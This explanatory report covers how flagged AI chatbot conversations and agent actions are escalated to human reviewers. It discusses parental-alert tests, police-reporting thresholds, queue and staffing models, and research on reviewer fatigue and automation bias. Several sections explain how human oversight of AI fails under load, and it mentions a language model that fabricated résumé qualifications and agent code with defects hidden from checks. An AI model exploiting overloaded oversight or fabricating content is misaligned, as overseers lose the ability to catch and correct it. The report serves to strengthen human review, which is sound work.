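The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* describes how researchers tested the safeguards. Researchers posed as teenagers in the San Francisco Bay Area and tried more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after, and a group of experts assessed the replies. To test the parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts for users aged 13 to 17, linked them to parent accounts, and talked about suicide,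 self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour.

None of those new accounts produced an alert during the sessions, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk*. In their broader testing, the researchers received four alerts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about an eating disorder, all from accounts with longer conversation histories. ChatGPT also left out more than a quarter of the referrals to crisis services that the researchers thought it should have made.

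OpenAI called the testing flawed. After the tests, it told Common Sense Media that parent and teen accounts have to be linked for three hours before alerts can go out. It argued that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some, but not all, of its accounts were inside the three-hour window, and stood by its findings.

The objection weakens the result more if fewer accounts were past the window. Suppose the system sent an alert in 20% of such conversations. With thirteen eligible accounts, the chance of seeing no alerts would be about 5% (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055), so their absence would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate was below 20%. With only five, the chance would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the test would provide little evidence about the rate. Even then, a system that worked nearly every time would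 be very unlikely to miss all five.

The three-hour delay is a weakness in the product, regardless of its effect on the test. A parent who links the accounts because a child seems to be in trouble that evening would get no alert for the first three hours, and may not know about the delay.

The results don't show which step failed. The guardrail may never have flagged the conversations, reviewers may have dismissed the flags because a new account gave them little context, or reviewers may have been slow. OpenAI promises no review time for these alerts, so the lack of an alert during a one-hour session doesn't rule out one that would have come later. The four alerts from older accounts don't show which explanation is right, because older accounts give the system more history and are more likely to have passed the linking window.

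Some failures happened before any review could start. Testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then mentioned middle school or said they were 13. The accounts did not switch to the teen version, so parental alerts would not help a child whom the system mistook for an adult in this way.

The institute also said that ChatGPT failed tests tied to three requirements of Adam's Law in California, covering crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance. The law's main duties have not begun, and it accepts a helpline link in place of a notice to a parent, which weakens the claim about alerts. Common Sense Media sponsored the law, so it has an interest in how people interpret it. But the institute gets part of its funding from the industry, including the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI also endorsed the law. OpenAI checked a draft of the report for factual errors but had no say over the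 findings.

### When to call the police

People who disagree about how sure a company should be before it reports a user usually cite Tumbler Ridge on one side and the Florida case on the other. OpenAI has since moved towards earlier reporting with its flexible criteria, but a referral still requires an imminent and credible risk.

One argument for earlier reports to police is that someone may fantasise about an attack for months before choosing a date, so a rule that requires an imminent threat leaves very little time to act. Police can also check things that a reviewer cannot, such as whether the user has guns or whether a former partner has received threats. In Florida, those checks led from a worrying chat log to a criminal case within six days. Banning a user without reporting them can make matters worse, because they may move to another account or another company's chatbot, where nobody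 knows their history.

The main argument against a looser rule for reporting users to the police is the number of people who would be reported by mistake. Suppose that reviewers examine 100,000 users a year for possible violence, and that ten of those users would go on to attack someone. A strict rule leads to reports on four of the ten and 0.1% of the others, about 104 people in all. A looser rule leads to reports on eight of the ten and 2% of the others, about 2,008 people. The police would then hear about four more attackers, but also about roughly 1,900 more people who would not have attacked anyone.

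These numbers are invented, and "would not have attacked anyone" doesn't mean that a report was useless, as the Florida stalking shows. But they illustrate how the disagreement depends on what the police do with a weak report. If an officer checks a database and makes a phone call, 475 extra reports for each additional attacker may be acceptable. If armed officers go to the door of somebody who was writing a novel or having a breakdown, that is far too many. A report also moves the case into another organisation's queue, and police who receive 2,000 tips, only eight of them real, may start to dismiss them all. OpenAI raised part of this objection when it explained its decision on the Tumbler Ridge account, saying that it had to weigh the possibility of violence against privacy and the distress that police contact can cause when the evidence is thin.

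Privacy is a separate objection, since it applies even when a report turns out to be right. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told Waldvogel and De Vynck that chat logs reveal more than search histories because people explain their background and reasoning as well as asking a question. These conversations have no special legal protection in the United States. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's chats with Claude about his legal defence were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer. Altman has argued that conversations with AI deserve protection like that for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. His position is in tension with a policy of scanning chats and reporting some of them, but the two can be reconciled, since therapists in many US states may or must break confidence when a patient seriously threatens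 someone.

Some people who have violent thoughts but never act on them may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported. Suicidal people may avoid it too. OpenAI has said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but few users know which cases a company reports. A stricter reporting policy could therefore undo the good a chatbot does when it steers such people towards help. This worry is plausible, but case reports can't test it because people who decide not to write to a chatbot leave no record.

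On balance, OpenAI was right to stop treating a missing date or target as a reason not to report. A reviewer can often judge whether a threat is serious without knowing the planned date, and Tumbler Ridge shows that the lack of a date is weak evidence that a threat isn't serious. The case for relaxing the credibility requirement is much weaker, because that requirement is the main protection against needless reports. A company also has options between a ban and a call to the police, such as investigating further, bringing in a threat-assessment specialist, or looking for the user's other accounts. Looking for other accounts might have mattered most in Tumbler Ridge.

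### Why cases give no failure rate

These cases don't show how often review fails, because the total number of comparable cases is not available. One disastrous decision not to report would imply a much higher failure rate if OpenAI's staff weighed 50 similar cases that year than if they weighed 50,000. The company declined to tell Waldvogel and De Vynck how many users it had reported to the police. It does publish figures on the user data it hands over at governments' request. These covered more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, but they don't include OpenAI's own decisions to report someone.

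The known cases are also unrepresentative. Missed threats make the news if somebody dies and the chat logs come out, and successful reports do if they lead to an arrest. When a reviewer correctly dismisses a short story about a murder, the decision doesn't make the news, and a person who gets a needless visit from the police may never learn that a chatbot company's report led to it. Waldvogel and De Vynck found 12 court cases from the past two years that cited chatbot logs, and they note that police don't have to present in court all the evidence they collect. Many of those logs came from phone searches or civil lawsuits, with no flag or reviewer involved.

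Even with more complete records, it would be hard to tell whether the reviews counted as successes prevented any harm. The Florida man did not attack his former girlfriend after OpenAI reported him, which could mean that the report prevented a murder or that he was never going to commit one.

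## Queue models: thresholds, staffing and waiting time

Queue models give a company rough estimates of how many reviewers it needs and how long a flag will wait if it hires fewer, which it can't work out from case reports. The models use the number of flags that arrive, the time a review takes and the number of people on duty. Their estimates are unreliable if those numbers or the assumptions behind the formulas are wrong.

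### When to ask a person

In selective classification, a classifier decides the cases it is confident about and leaves the rest to someone else. The idea goes back to a rejection rule that C. K. Chow published in 1957, and it involves choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose we assign a loss of 50 to missing a violation, 5 to acting against a harmless user and 1 to a review. If the guardrail's estimated probability of a violation is p, the expected loss is 50p for letting the turn through and 5(1 − p) for acting on it. A review is worthwhile only when both figures are above 1, so p must be between 2% and 80%. Below that range the system should let the turn pass, and above it the system should act on its own.

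Real costs are harder to determine. *LLM Performance Predictors* estimates the cost of an undetected error from the customers a business would lose, and puts the cost of a review at about 64% of that amount. At that ratio, even a flawless reviewer is worth using only when the model is more than about 64% likely to be wrong. The ratio would be unacceptable for death threats, so a company needs different costs for different kinds of violation.

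The rule also fails if the guardrail's probabilities are unreliable. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports that a fixed break-even rule sent every ticket to people in seven setups that used a prompted language model, because the models' confidence scores were too weak to trust. This prevented automatic mistakes but saved no work. Thresholds chosen on a separate set of labelled tickets lowered the estimated cost for all four trained classifiers.

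Learning to defer also takes account of the reviewer's accuracy. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) state that the ideal rule is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. Suppose a guardrail has a 70% chance of being right about each of two messages, one full of local slang and one about chemistry. It should pass the first to a reviewer who gets such messages right 90% of the time, but keep the second if reviewers get chemistry messages right only 60% of the time.

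Reviewers' mistakes can greatly change which outputs are worth reviewing. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes both the cost of a review and the human error rate in its break-even thresholds. Doing the same in the example above, with reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time, shrinks the range worth reviewing from 2–80% to about 3–37%. Most of the change is at the upper end, because reviewers sometimes release a real violation, a loss of 50, while acting automatically risks a loss of only 5. This result depends on assigning a low loss to acting against a harmless user, which is reasonable if the action is blocking a reply but not if it is calling the police.

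Where a case goes can also depend on why the model is uncertain. *LLM Performance Predictors* describes a system in which the model can label the evidence inconclusive or report that the policy doesn't cover the case. Cases with inconclusive evidence go to senior reviewers. Gaps in the policy go to the people who write it, because a reviewer can't resolve them by rereading the conversation.

All of these rules look at one turn at a time, as if a reviewer were always free.

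### Why waits grow so fast

Little's law connects the length of a queue with the time spent in it:

average number of flags waiting = flags arriving per hour × average wait in hours.

The invented service from the first section gets 10,800 flags a day, or 450 an hour. If 900 flags are waiting on average, Little's law gives an average wait of two hours. The law holds whatever order reviewers work in, provided the queue isn't growing over the long run, so a manager can use it to check a reported waiting time against the size of the queue.

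Predicting the wait takes one more number, u, the share of time that the reviewer is busy. For a single reviewer,

mean wait = service time × u ÷ (1 − u).

If a review takes three minutes on average, the average wait for a flag is 9 minutes at 75% load, 27 minutes at 90% and 57 minutes at 95%. At 100% the expected wait has no limit. Flags arrive in clumps, and a reviewer catches up during the quiet spells. A quarter of the shift is free for catching up at 75% load but only a twentieth at 95%, so at the higher load one clump is often still there when the next arrives.

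The formula assumes that flags arrive at random and that the standard deviation of review times equals their mean. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version, which multiplies the average wait by (1 + c²) ÷ 2, where c² is the variance of the review time divided by the square of its mean. In the simple formula, c² is 1. If nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth, a long and ambiguous conversation, takes 21, the mean is still three minutes, but c² is 4, and the average wait at 90% load rises from 27 minutes to about 68. A company that knows only its average review time can therefore badly underestimate the wait.

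Flags wait much less time when reviewers share a queue. At 90% load, the average wait is about two minutes with ten reviewers sharing one queue, against 27 minutes with a single reviewer, because a long case occupies only one of the ten. The single-reviewer formula still applies to a lone Finnish speaker on the night shift, or to an adjudicator who takes every disputed case. Bartolucci and Vivo similarly argue that the real limit in an organisation is often a small group of senior reviewers or specialists, which can't be seen from total headcount.

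Delays rise sharply close to full load, even for large teams. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built for its review queues. In one example, the company considered moving a queue to reviewers in Texas, which would have raised their workload from 1,601 hours (96.4% of the 1,660 available) to 1,653 (99.6%). In the simulation, this 3% increase in work raised the average time from a job's arrival to its decision about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

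Facebook used a simulator because its queues didn't meet the assumptions of the textbook formulas. Arrivals and staffing changed over time, and the company didn't always have enough reviewers for the work. The formulas are still useful for making a first estimate and explaining why a team that is only slightly busier can fall far behind.

### Staffing the invented service

If each reviewer handles 120 flags a day (six hours of three-minute reviews), the invented service needs at least 90 reviewers at work each day for its 10,800 daily flags. That would put them at 100% load, while 100 reviewers would reduce the load to 90%. If the service runs all week and employees work five days in seven, it needs 126 employees to have 90 present each day.

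Suppose the team has 75 reviewers. They review 9,000 flags a day, and the backlog grows by 1,800 a day. After 30 days, 54,000 flags are waiting, which is six days' work for the whole team. If reviewers take the oldest first, a threat that arrives on day 31 will wait about six days. The new backlog is the old one plus arrivals minus cases resolved, and never less than zero. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses the same formula for questions that coding agents refer to people.

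Hiring 15 more people at that point would stop the backlog from growing but leave the wait at five days, since 90 reviewers can only keep pace with new arrivals. A team of 100 would review 1,200 more items a day than arrive and clear the backlog in 45 days.

The company could raise the threshold instead. Suppose a stricter setting has 75% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
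|---|---:|---:|
| Flags a day | 10,800 | 5,750 |
| Violations flagged | 800 | 750 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 250 |
| Precision | 7.4% | 13.0% |
| Minimum reviewers | 90 | 48 |

The stricter threshold requires 42 fewer reviewers but misses 50 more violations a day. The original threshold catches those 50 by adding about 5,050 flags, so reviewers read about 100 extra flags, or five hours' worth, for each extra violation. That is a waste of reviewers' time for spam but may well be worth it for plans to kill someone, which is a good reason to set the threshold separately for each kind of violation.

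With only 75 reviewers, more violations get reviewed under the stricter threshold, even though it flags fewer. Under the original threshold, reviewers who take items in order of arrival reach about 667 of the 800 violations flagged each day, and the rest add to the backlog. Under the stricter one, they quickly reach all 750.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, treats the escalation rule and the number of staff as one decision. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that if demand keeps growing and review capacity doesn't, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of cases admitted to review keeps falling. If a service's flags grew by 5% a month and its staff stayed the same, it would have room for only about 56% of them after a year. The company can choose which flags to leave out, or reviewers can get through more by reading each one less carefully.

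Bartolucci and Vivo derive that second outcome from their model. When the queue is long, time spent on one case delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to keep total costs down lets more low- and medium-risk cases through unchecked and spends less time on the rest. Some of the resulting mistakes create more work. If one decision in fifty led to an appeal that took half an hour, the average time per flag would rise from 3 minutes to 3.6, and the invented service would need 108 reviewers instead of 90.

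A fixed threshold also wastes capacity when the load changes from hour to hour. It sends reviewers too much during a news event and too little on a quiet Sunday, when they could have checked some less suspicious turns. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a rule that takes the queue into account. For each post, the algorithm estimates the expected harm if nobody reviews it and the delay that one more case would cause, based on how many similar posts are already waiting. It sends the post to a reviewer only if the expected harm outweighs the delay. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) accounts for congestion in a similar way, with a fixed penalty per review and a further penalty that rises more and more steeply as the queue grows.

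Lykouris and Weng proved that, in their model, avoidable loss grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay visible if everything is left to the AI or everything is sent to people. Under their rule, it grows only with the square root of that time. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it doesn't cover cases where a crowded queue also makes them careless.

### Urgent flags first

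Severity tiers protect the cases where an hour matters. Take a single reviewer at 95% load, where every flag waits 57 minutes on average, and suppose that a tenth of the flags are urgent. The reviewer finishes the current case and then always takes an urgent one if there is one. If s is the service time, u the total load and u₁ the load from urgent flags alone, the average waits are

urgent: s × u ÷ (1 − u₁)

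routine: s × u ÷ ((1 − u₁) × (1 − u)).

Urgent flags now wait about 3 minutes and routine ones 63. The tiers don't reduce the reviewers' work, and the average wait over all flags is still 57 minutes. The routine flags, nine-tenths of the total, wait 6 minutes longer than before, and the urgent ones wait 54 minutes less. The benefit shrinks if staff or software label too many flags as urgent. With nine in ten flags in the top tier, urgent flags wait nearly 20 minutes.

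An urgent case that the system marks as routine waits 63 minutes, about twenty times as long as a correctly marked one and longer than it would have waited without tiers. In an overloaded service, the difference grows to days. If a tenth of the invented service's flags are urgent, 75 reviewers can handle all the urgent flags promptly, but the backlog then consists entirely of routine flags, and after 30 days a new routine flag waits almost a week.

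Such mistakes are hard to avoid because the tier has to be based on a guess about severity. Makhijani and colleagues note that nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has reviewed it. A classifier that underestimates severity, as OpenAI's sometimes did, would put a dangerous conversation behind thousands of harmless ones.

One remedy is to raise a flag's priority as it waits. In Facebook's simulation, priority was the estimated probability that a case would need escalation plus a term that grew with time in the queue. When the waiting term had more weight, fewer jobs missed their deadline, but cases that needed escalation waited longer. Another remedy is to reserve part of the reviewers' time for the lower tiers, because under a strict ranking, reviewers qualified for two queues may never get to the less important one. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a 60:40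 split of reviewers' time and found that ranking worked better when reviewers were scarce, but the split worked better once there were enough of them.

How long a tier can safely wait depends on what can still be undone. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the time in which an agent's action can be reversed. If no reviewer can look at the request within that time, the system must treat the action as denied. This works for an agent that wants to delete a database, because nothing is deleted until someone approves, but not for a user who has threatened a neighbour, because the user can still act after the company locks the account.

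### Measures that expose old flags

A service level such as 95% within one hour sets no limit on how long the other 5% of flags can wait. In the invented service, that 5% is 540 flags a day, and a company can meet the target even if nobody ever opens them. The mean waiting time has a similar weakness because staff usually calculate it from finished reviews, which leave out flags that are still waiting.

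Suppose the invented service has enough reviewers for everything except 300 flags a day in a language that none of them reads. They handle each of the other 10,500 in ten minutes. After 30 days, the figures look like this:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---:|
| Mean wait of reviewed flags | 10 minutes |
| Reviewed flags that met the one-hour target | 100% |
| Received flags that met the one-hour target | 97.2% |
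| Open flags more than an hour old | About 9,000 |
| Age of the oldest open flag | 30 days |

The first three results would meet a 95% target, but the last two would be alarming. An understaffed team that reviews the newest flags first produces the same pattern on a larger scale. It handles the day's latest flags within minutes while older ones keep waiting.

The simplest warning is the age of the oldest open flag, which staff should track separately for each tier and language. A months-long backlog of the kind a former OpenAI investigator described would be obvious from this figure, even if the mean wait looked acceptable. The backlog, measured in days of work, shows how long it would take to clear. Staff should calculate the service level over all flags received in a period and count those still open past the deadline as failures. They should measure waiting time from the user's message.

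Measures of speed can reward reviewers for clicking through cases without reading them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on a case and how many planted errors they catch, alongside approvals per hour. It also proposes a limit on the load per reviewer in each risk tier. If the load exceeds that limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause the less important agents or add reviewers.

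### A simulated reviewer who tires

The formulas so far assume that a reviewer's hundredth decision is as reliable as the first. Turan (2026) drops that assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, which studies people who approve the actions of coding agents. Turan labelled 125 possible actions, most chosen to be difficult, as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31). A guard made of fixed rules and a language model scored each action's risk from 0 to 100, and the system escalated every action above a threshold.

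When the reviewer never made mistakes, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to escalate almost everything, partly because Turan set the penalty for allowing an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm, and partly because the guard could not separate the hard cases.

Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every further review, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer hits that floor at the 65th action and then misses four dangerous actions in five. The results for three capacities were:

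| Reviews before tiring | Best share to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer got fewer cases, the guard let some dangerous actions through, but the reviewer caught more of the rest. As the share of cases sent to the reviewer rose past the best level, the larger problem shifted from the guard's misses to the reviewer's.

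Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and the result follows from that curve. If the reviewer's accuracy had levelled off at 90% instead of 20%, full escalation would have let through at most 10% of the danger, and the case against it would have been much weaker. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break or hands over to a colleague. With enough reviewers to keep everyone below capacity, they would catch everything in this model, so the model supports hiring more people as much as escalating less.

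The exact percentages probably won't carry over to a chatbot's flag queue either, because two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, while more than nine in ten flags in the invented service are false.

Turan also measured how far reviewers agreed about what was risky, using a language model to play three reviewer personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. These results show that the instructions given to a model can change its verdicts a good deal, but they do not show how often human reviewers disagree.

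### Assigning cases within workload limits

Some learning-to-defer methods include workload limits in the routing rule. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents one for bank fraud alerts, called DeCCaF. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be right on each alert, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the total expected cost of errors without giving any analyst more cases than they can handle. Assigning cases one by one would fill the best analyst's workload with whichever cases arrived first.

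DeCCaF needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which suits review software that assigns each job to one person. It also needs the correct answer for those cases. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and did better than the rival methods in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms cost least and the alert rate was low, it did no better than assigning alerts at random.

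DeCCaF limits how many cases an analyst gets but assumes that the analyst stays equally accurate throughout. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets accuracy change with the number of cases handled so far. Its method, FALCON, learns which images to send to a person over a session of 100 or 200, with a lower and an upper limit on the person's share. It may keep an easy image away from a fresh reviewer to save the reviewer's effort for a hard one later. FALCON was more accurate than methods that assume constant performance, at every tested split of work between person and machine. But the reviewers were again simulated. Their accuracy rose briefly as they warmed up and then fell, in one set of tests to between 40% and 50%. Such a large drop gives an advantage to a method designed for reviewers who tire.

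Mou and colleagues' method tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and sends fewer cases when the expert starts making mistakes, so it doesn't need a fatigue curve in advance. Their simulated experts followed accuracy curves from real annotators in an image task and invented curves in a hate speech task, and the method beat standard learning to defer in both. In a real queue, though, someone would have to check some of each reviewer's decisions soon after they were made, because dismissing a flag doesn't show whether the dismissal was correct.

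Smart assignment can also distort the record of each reviewer's accuracy. Alves and colleagues warn that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate will rise and a weaker colleague's may fall. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would let a company compare its reviewers fairly and notice when their accuracy changes.

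## Experiments and surveys on reviewers' accuracy, fatigue and distress

The simulations of tired reviewers used assumed fatigue curves. Psychologists and computer scientists have measured real people's accuracy and fatigue, but seldom with trained reviewers or flagged chatbot conversations. Much of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as finding weapons in X-rayed luggage, cancerous cells in medical images or hateful comments under news stories.

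### Missing what is rare

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage check cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when half of them did. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on spotting fake IDs, participants made more errors on mismatched photos when only 20% of the pairs were mismatched, and the same was true of matching photos when they were equally rare.

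Most of the effect comes from a change in how much evidence people demand before they say "yes". Signal detection theory separates this from the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A reviewer who catches 90% of violations and wrongly marks 10% of harmless turns as violations has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If c rises to 0.8 while d′ stays the same, the reviewer catches only about 68% of violations and wrongly marks about 2% of harmless turns. The miss rate rises from 10% to about 32%, although the reviewer can tell violations from harmless turns as well as before.

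*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Radiologists and security officers showed no reliable advantage over novices. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its true average may be smaller because small studies tended to report larger shifts. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

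In most of these experiments, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of the displays in the rare condition. About 7.4% of the invented service's flags are true, so a reviewer in its flag queue sees violations at a rate fairly close to that range. A person who labels randomly drawn turns sees one violation in 10,000 turns, and may miss many of the violations the sample was meant to reveal.

Reviewers of flagged outputs rarely learn whether they were right, which could weaken the effect or even reverse it. In these experiments, the shift was larger when participants got feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues also describe categorisation experiments without feedback in which participants instead stretched the category to include milder examples as clear ones became rarer. Deciding whether an angry message is a threat is arguably more like categorising than like searching for a gun in a suitcase.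 A company therefore shouldn't assume its reviewers are too lenient before testing them.

Adding reviewers does not always correct the bias. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of those images, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Voting improves accuracy only if each voter is right more often than not. If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of recognising a subtle threat, a majority of three will recognise it 35% of the time and a majority of seven only 29%.

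The same team then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. Participants also labelled images with known answers, mixed in with the others, and received feedback on them. When 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

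Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. With 20% positive feedback, the combined yes-or-no answers of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Combined probabilities, corrected using the images with known answers, missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Image classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels showed the same bias and missed 24%.

### Time on task

Reviewers may miss some problems because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering caused most misses of the rarer targets. If this also holds for reviewers, breaks and varied work would help more than instructions to be stricter.

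There is little evidence on how fast accuracy falls during a shift. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reports finding no published values for the effect of fatigue on annotation, so its simulation assumed that people start to tire after 50 labels.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) studied three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh. Two of the three annotators also produced more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch on, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. This fits the idea that they were labelling without much attention. But the sample is very small, and a batch that happened to contain more texts of one kind would also produce longer runs.

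Giving people some items a second time without telling them is a more direct test of consistency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) did this with two annotators who judged whether a turn of phrase was annoying. One gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. Neither drifted much within a batch, but one annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, a change that a check covering only one shift would have missed.

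People feel tired long before the end of a normal shift. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had 80 people in South Korea moderate 100 comments for a fictional news site, half of them hateful. The 20 who saw the comments unaltered took 18 minutes on average. Their mean fatigue score rose from 2.6 to 9.1 on a scale from −28 to 54, and their mood worsened sharply. Tired people don't necessarily make worse decisions, though, and none of these studies gives a defensible figure for how much accuracy falls per hour of review.

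### The guardrail's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Review software can create the same problem if a reviewer can uphold a flag with one click but has to fill in a form to dismiss it.

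The size of automation bias varies widely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identified an aircraft, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was weaker when domain experts did a task from their own work. Many of the studies that found a bias used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Trained reviewers may therefore do better than these experiments suggest, though *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research in which content moderators also relied too heavily on algorithmic suggestions.

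Explanations do not reliably reduce people's bias toward agreeing with AI advice. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with advice from an AI system. They agreed with it 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of bias, because people should agree with correct advice.

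The effect of following the guardrail depends on its precision. Suppose the invented service's reviewers, without seeing the guardrail's score, would uphold 80% of the true flags and dismiss all the false ones. If seeing the score led them to uphold 5% of the flags they would otherwise have dismissed, then each day they would catch 8 more violations but wrongly uphold flags on about 500 harmless turns. In a queue of 1,000 flags with 90% precision, the same change would catch 9 more violations and add 5 errors. A second model that marks most flags "probably harmless" would usually be right, but reviewers who followed it too readily would miss more of the few real violations.

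Park and colleagues cite several studies in which moderators worked faster when software highlighted offensive language or its targets. Such highlighting would help reviewers find one worrying sentence in a long conversation, but a reviewer who reads only that sentence may not notice that it comes from a short story.

People also trust work that merely looks finished. In the experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt very confident. Many checked the code, but used generic checks that could not have exposed the fault.

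### A human checkpoint in a hiring pipeline

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured which errors a careful reviewer removes from a language model's output. The model rewrote ten invented résumés to suit particular job descriptions, and often added qualifications that the candidates did not have. Takano, the only reviewer, checked 60 rewritten résumés against a list of true claims and corrected them. A second language model counted the fabrications before and after the corrections.

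| Kind of fabrication | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented identity details | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Items from a list of things the candidate lacked | 47 | 14 | 70% |
| Altered claims | 94 | 34 | 64% |
| Dropped qualifiers, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 55% |
| New unsupported claims | 244 | 111 | 55% |

Review reduced the average number of fabrications per résumé from 6.9 to 2.8, but 75% of the résumés still contained at least one. The reviewer caught obvious fabrications but missed nearly half of the subtle ones. Before review, 58 of the 60 résumés contained a fabrication, so rarity can't explain these misses.

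One reviewer's results can't show how people in general would perform, and the perfect score on identities is based on six cases. A reviewer who missed a third of such cases would still catch six in a row about 9% of the time. Takano also passed one résumé without making the edits it needed, and Takano's review added a fabrication to another that had been clean. Both errors occurred despite a written checking order and sessions limited to about two and a half hours.

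A stricter prompt that told the model not to add unsupported facts did better on the total count, cutting fabrications by 86%, although half of the résumés still had at least one. Human review was better at stopping claims that a job description had led the model to add. With the original prompt, 47% of these got through, compared with about 5% with the stricter prompt and 2% with the reviewer. The last step in the reviewer's written procedure was to check for this kind of claim, which suggests that a specific checklist helps more than a general instruction to be careful.

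### How far reviewers agree

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two reviewers who both dismiss nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two reviewers, and Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and graded scales. All three equal 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Chance agreement depends on how common violations are, so the same raw agreement can give very different kappas:

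| Share of items each reviewer calls a violation | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 7% | 95% | 87% | 0.62 |
| 3% | 95% | 94% | 0.14 |

A low kappa in a queue with few violations may therefore reflect their rarity as well as poor reviewing. It helps to report agreement on violations and on harmless items separately. A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because if they all share the bias that Epping and colleagues found, they will agree while missing the same violations.

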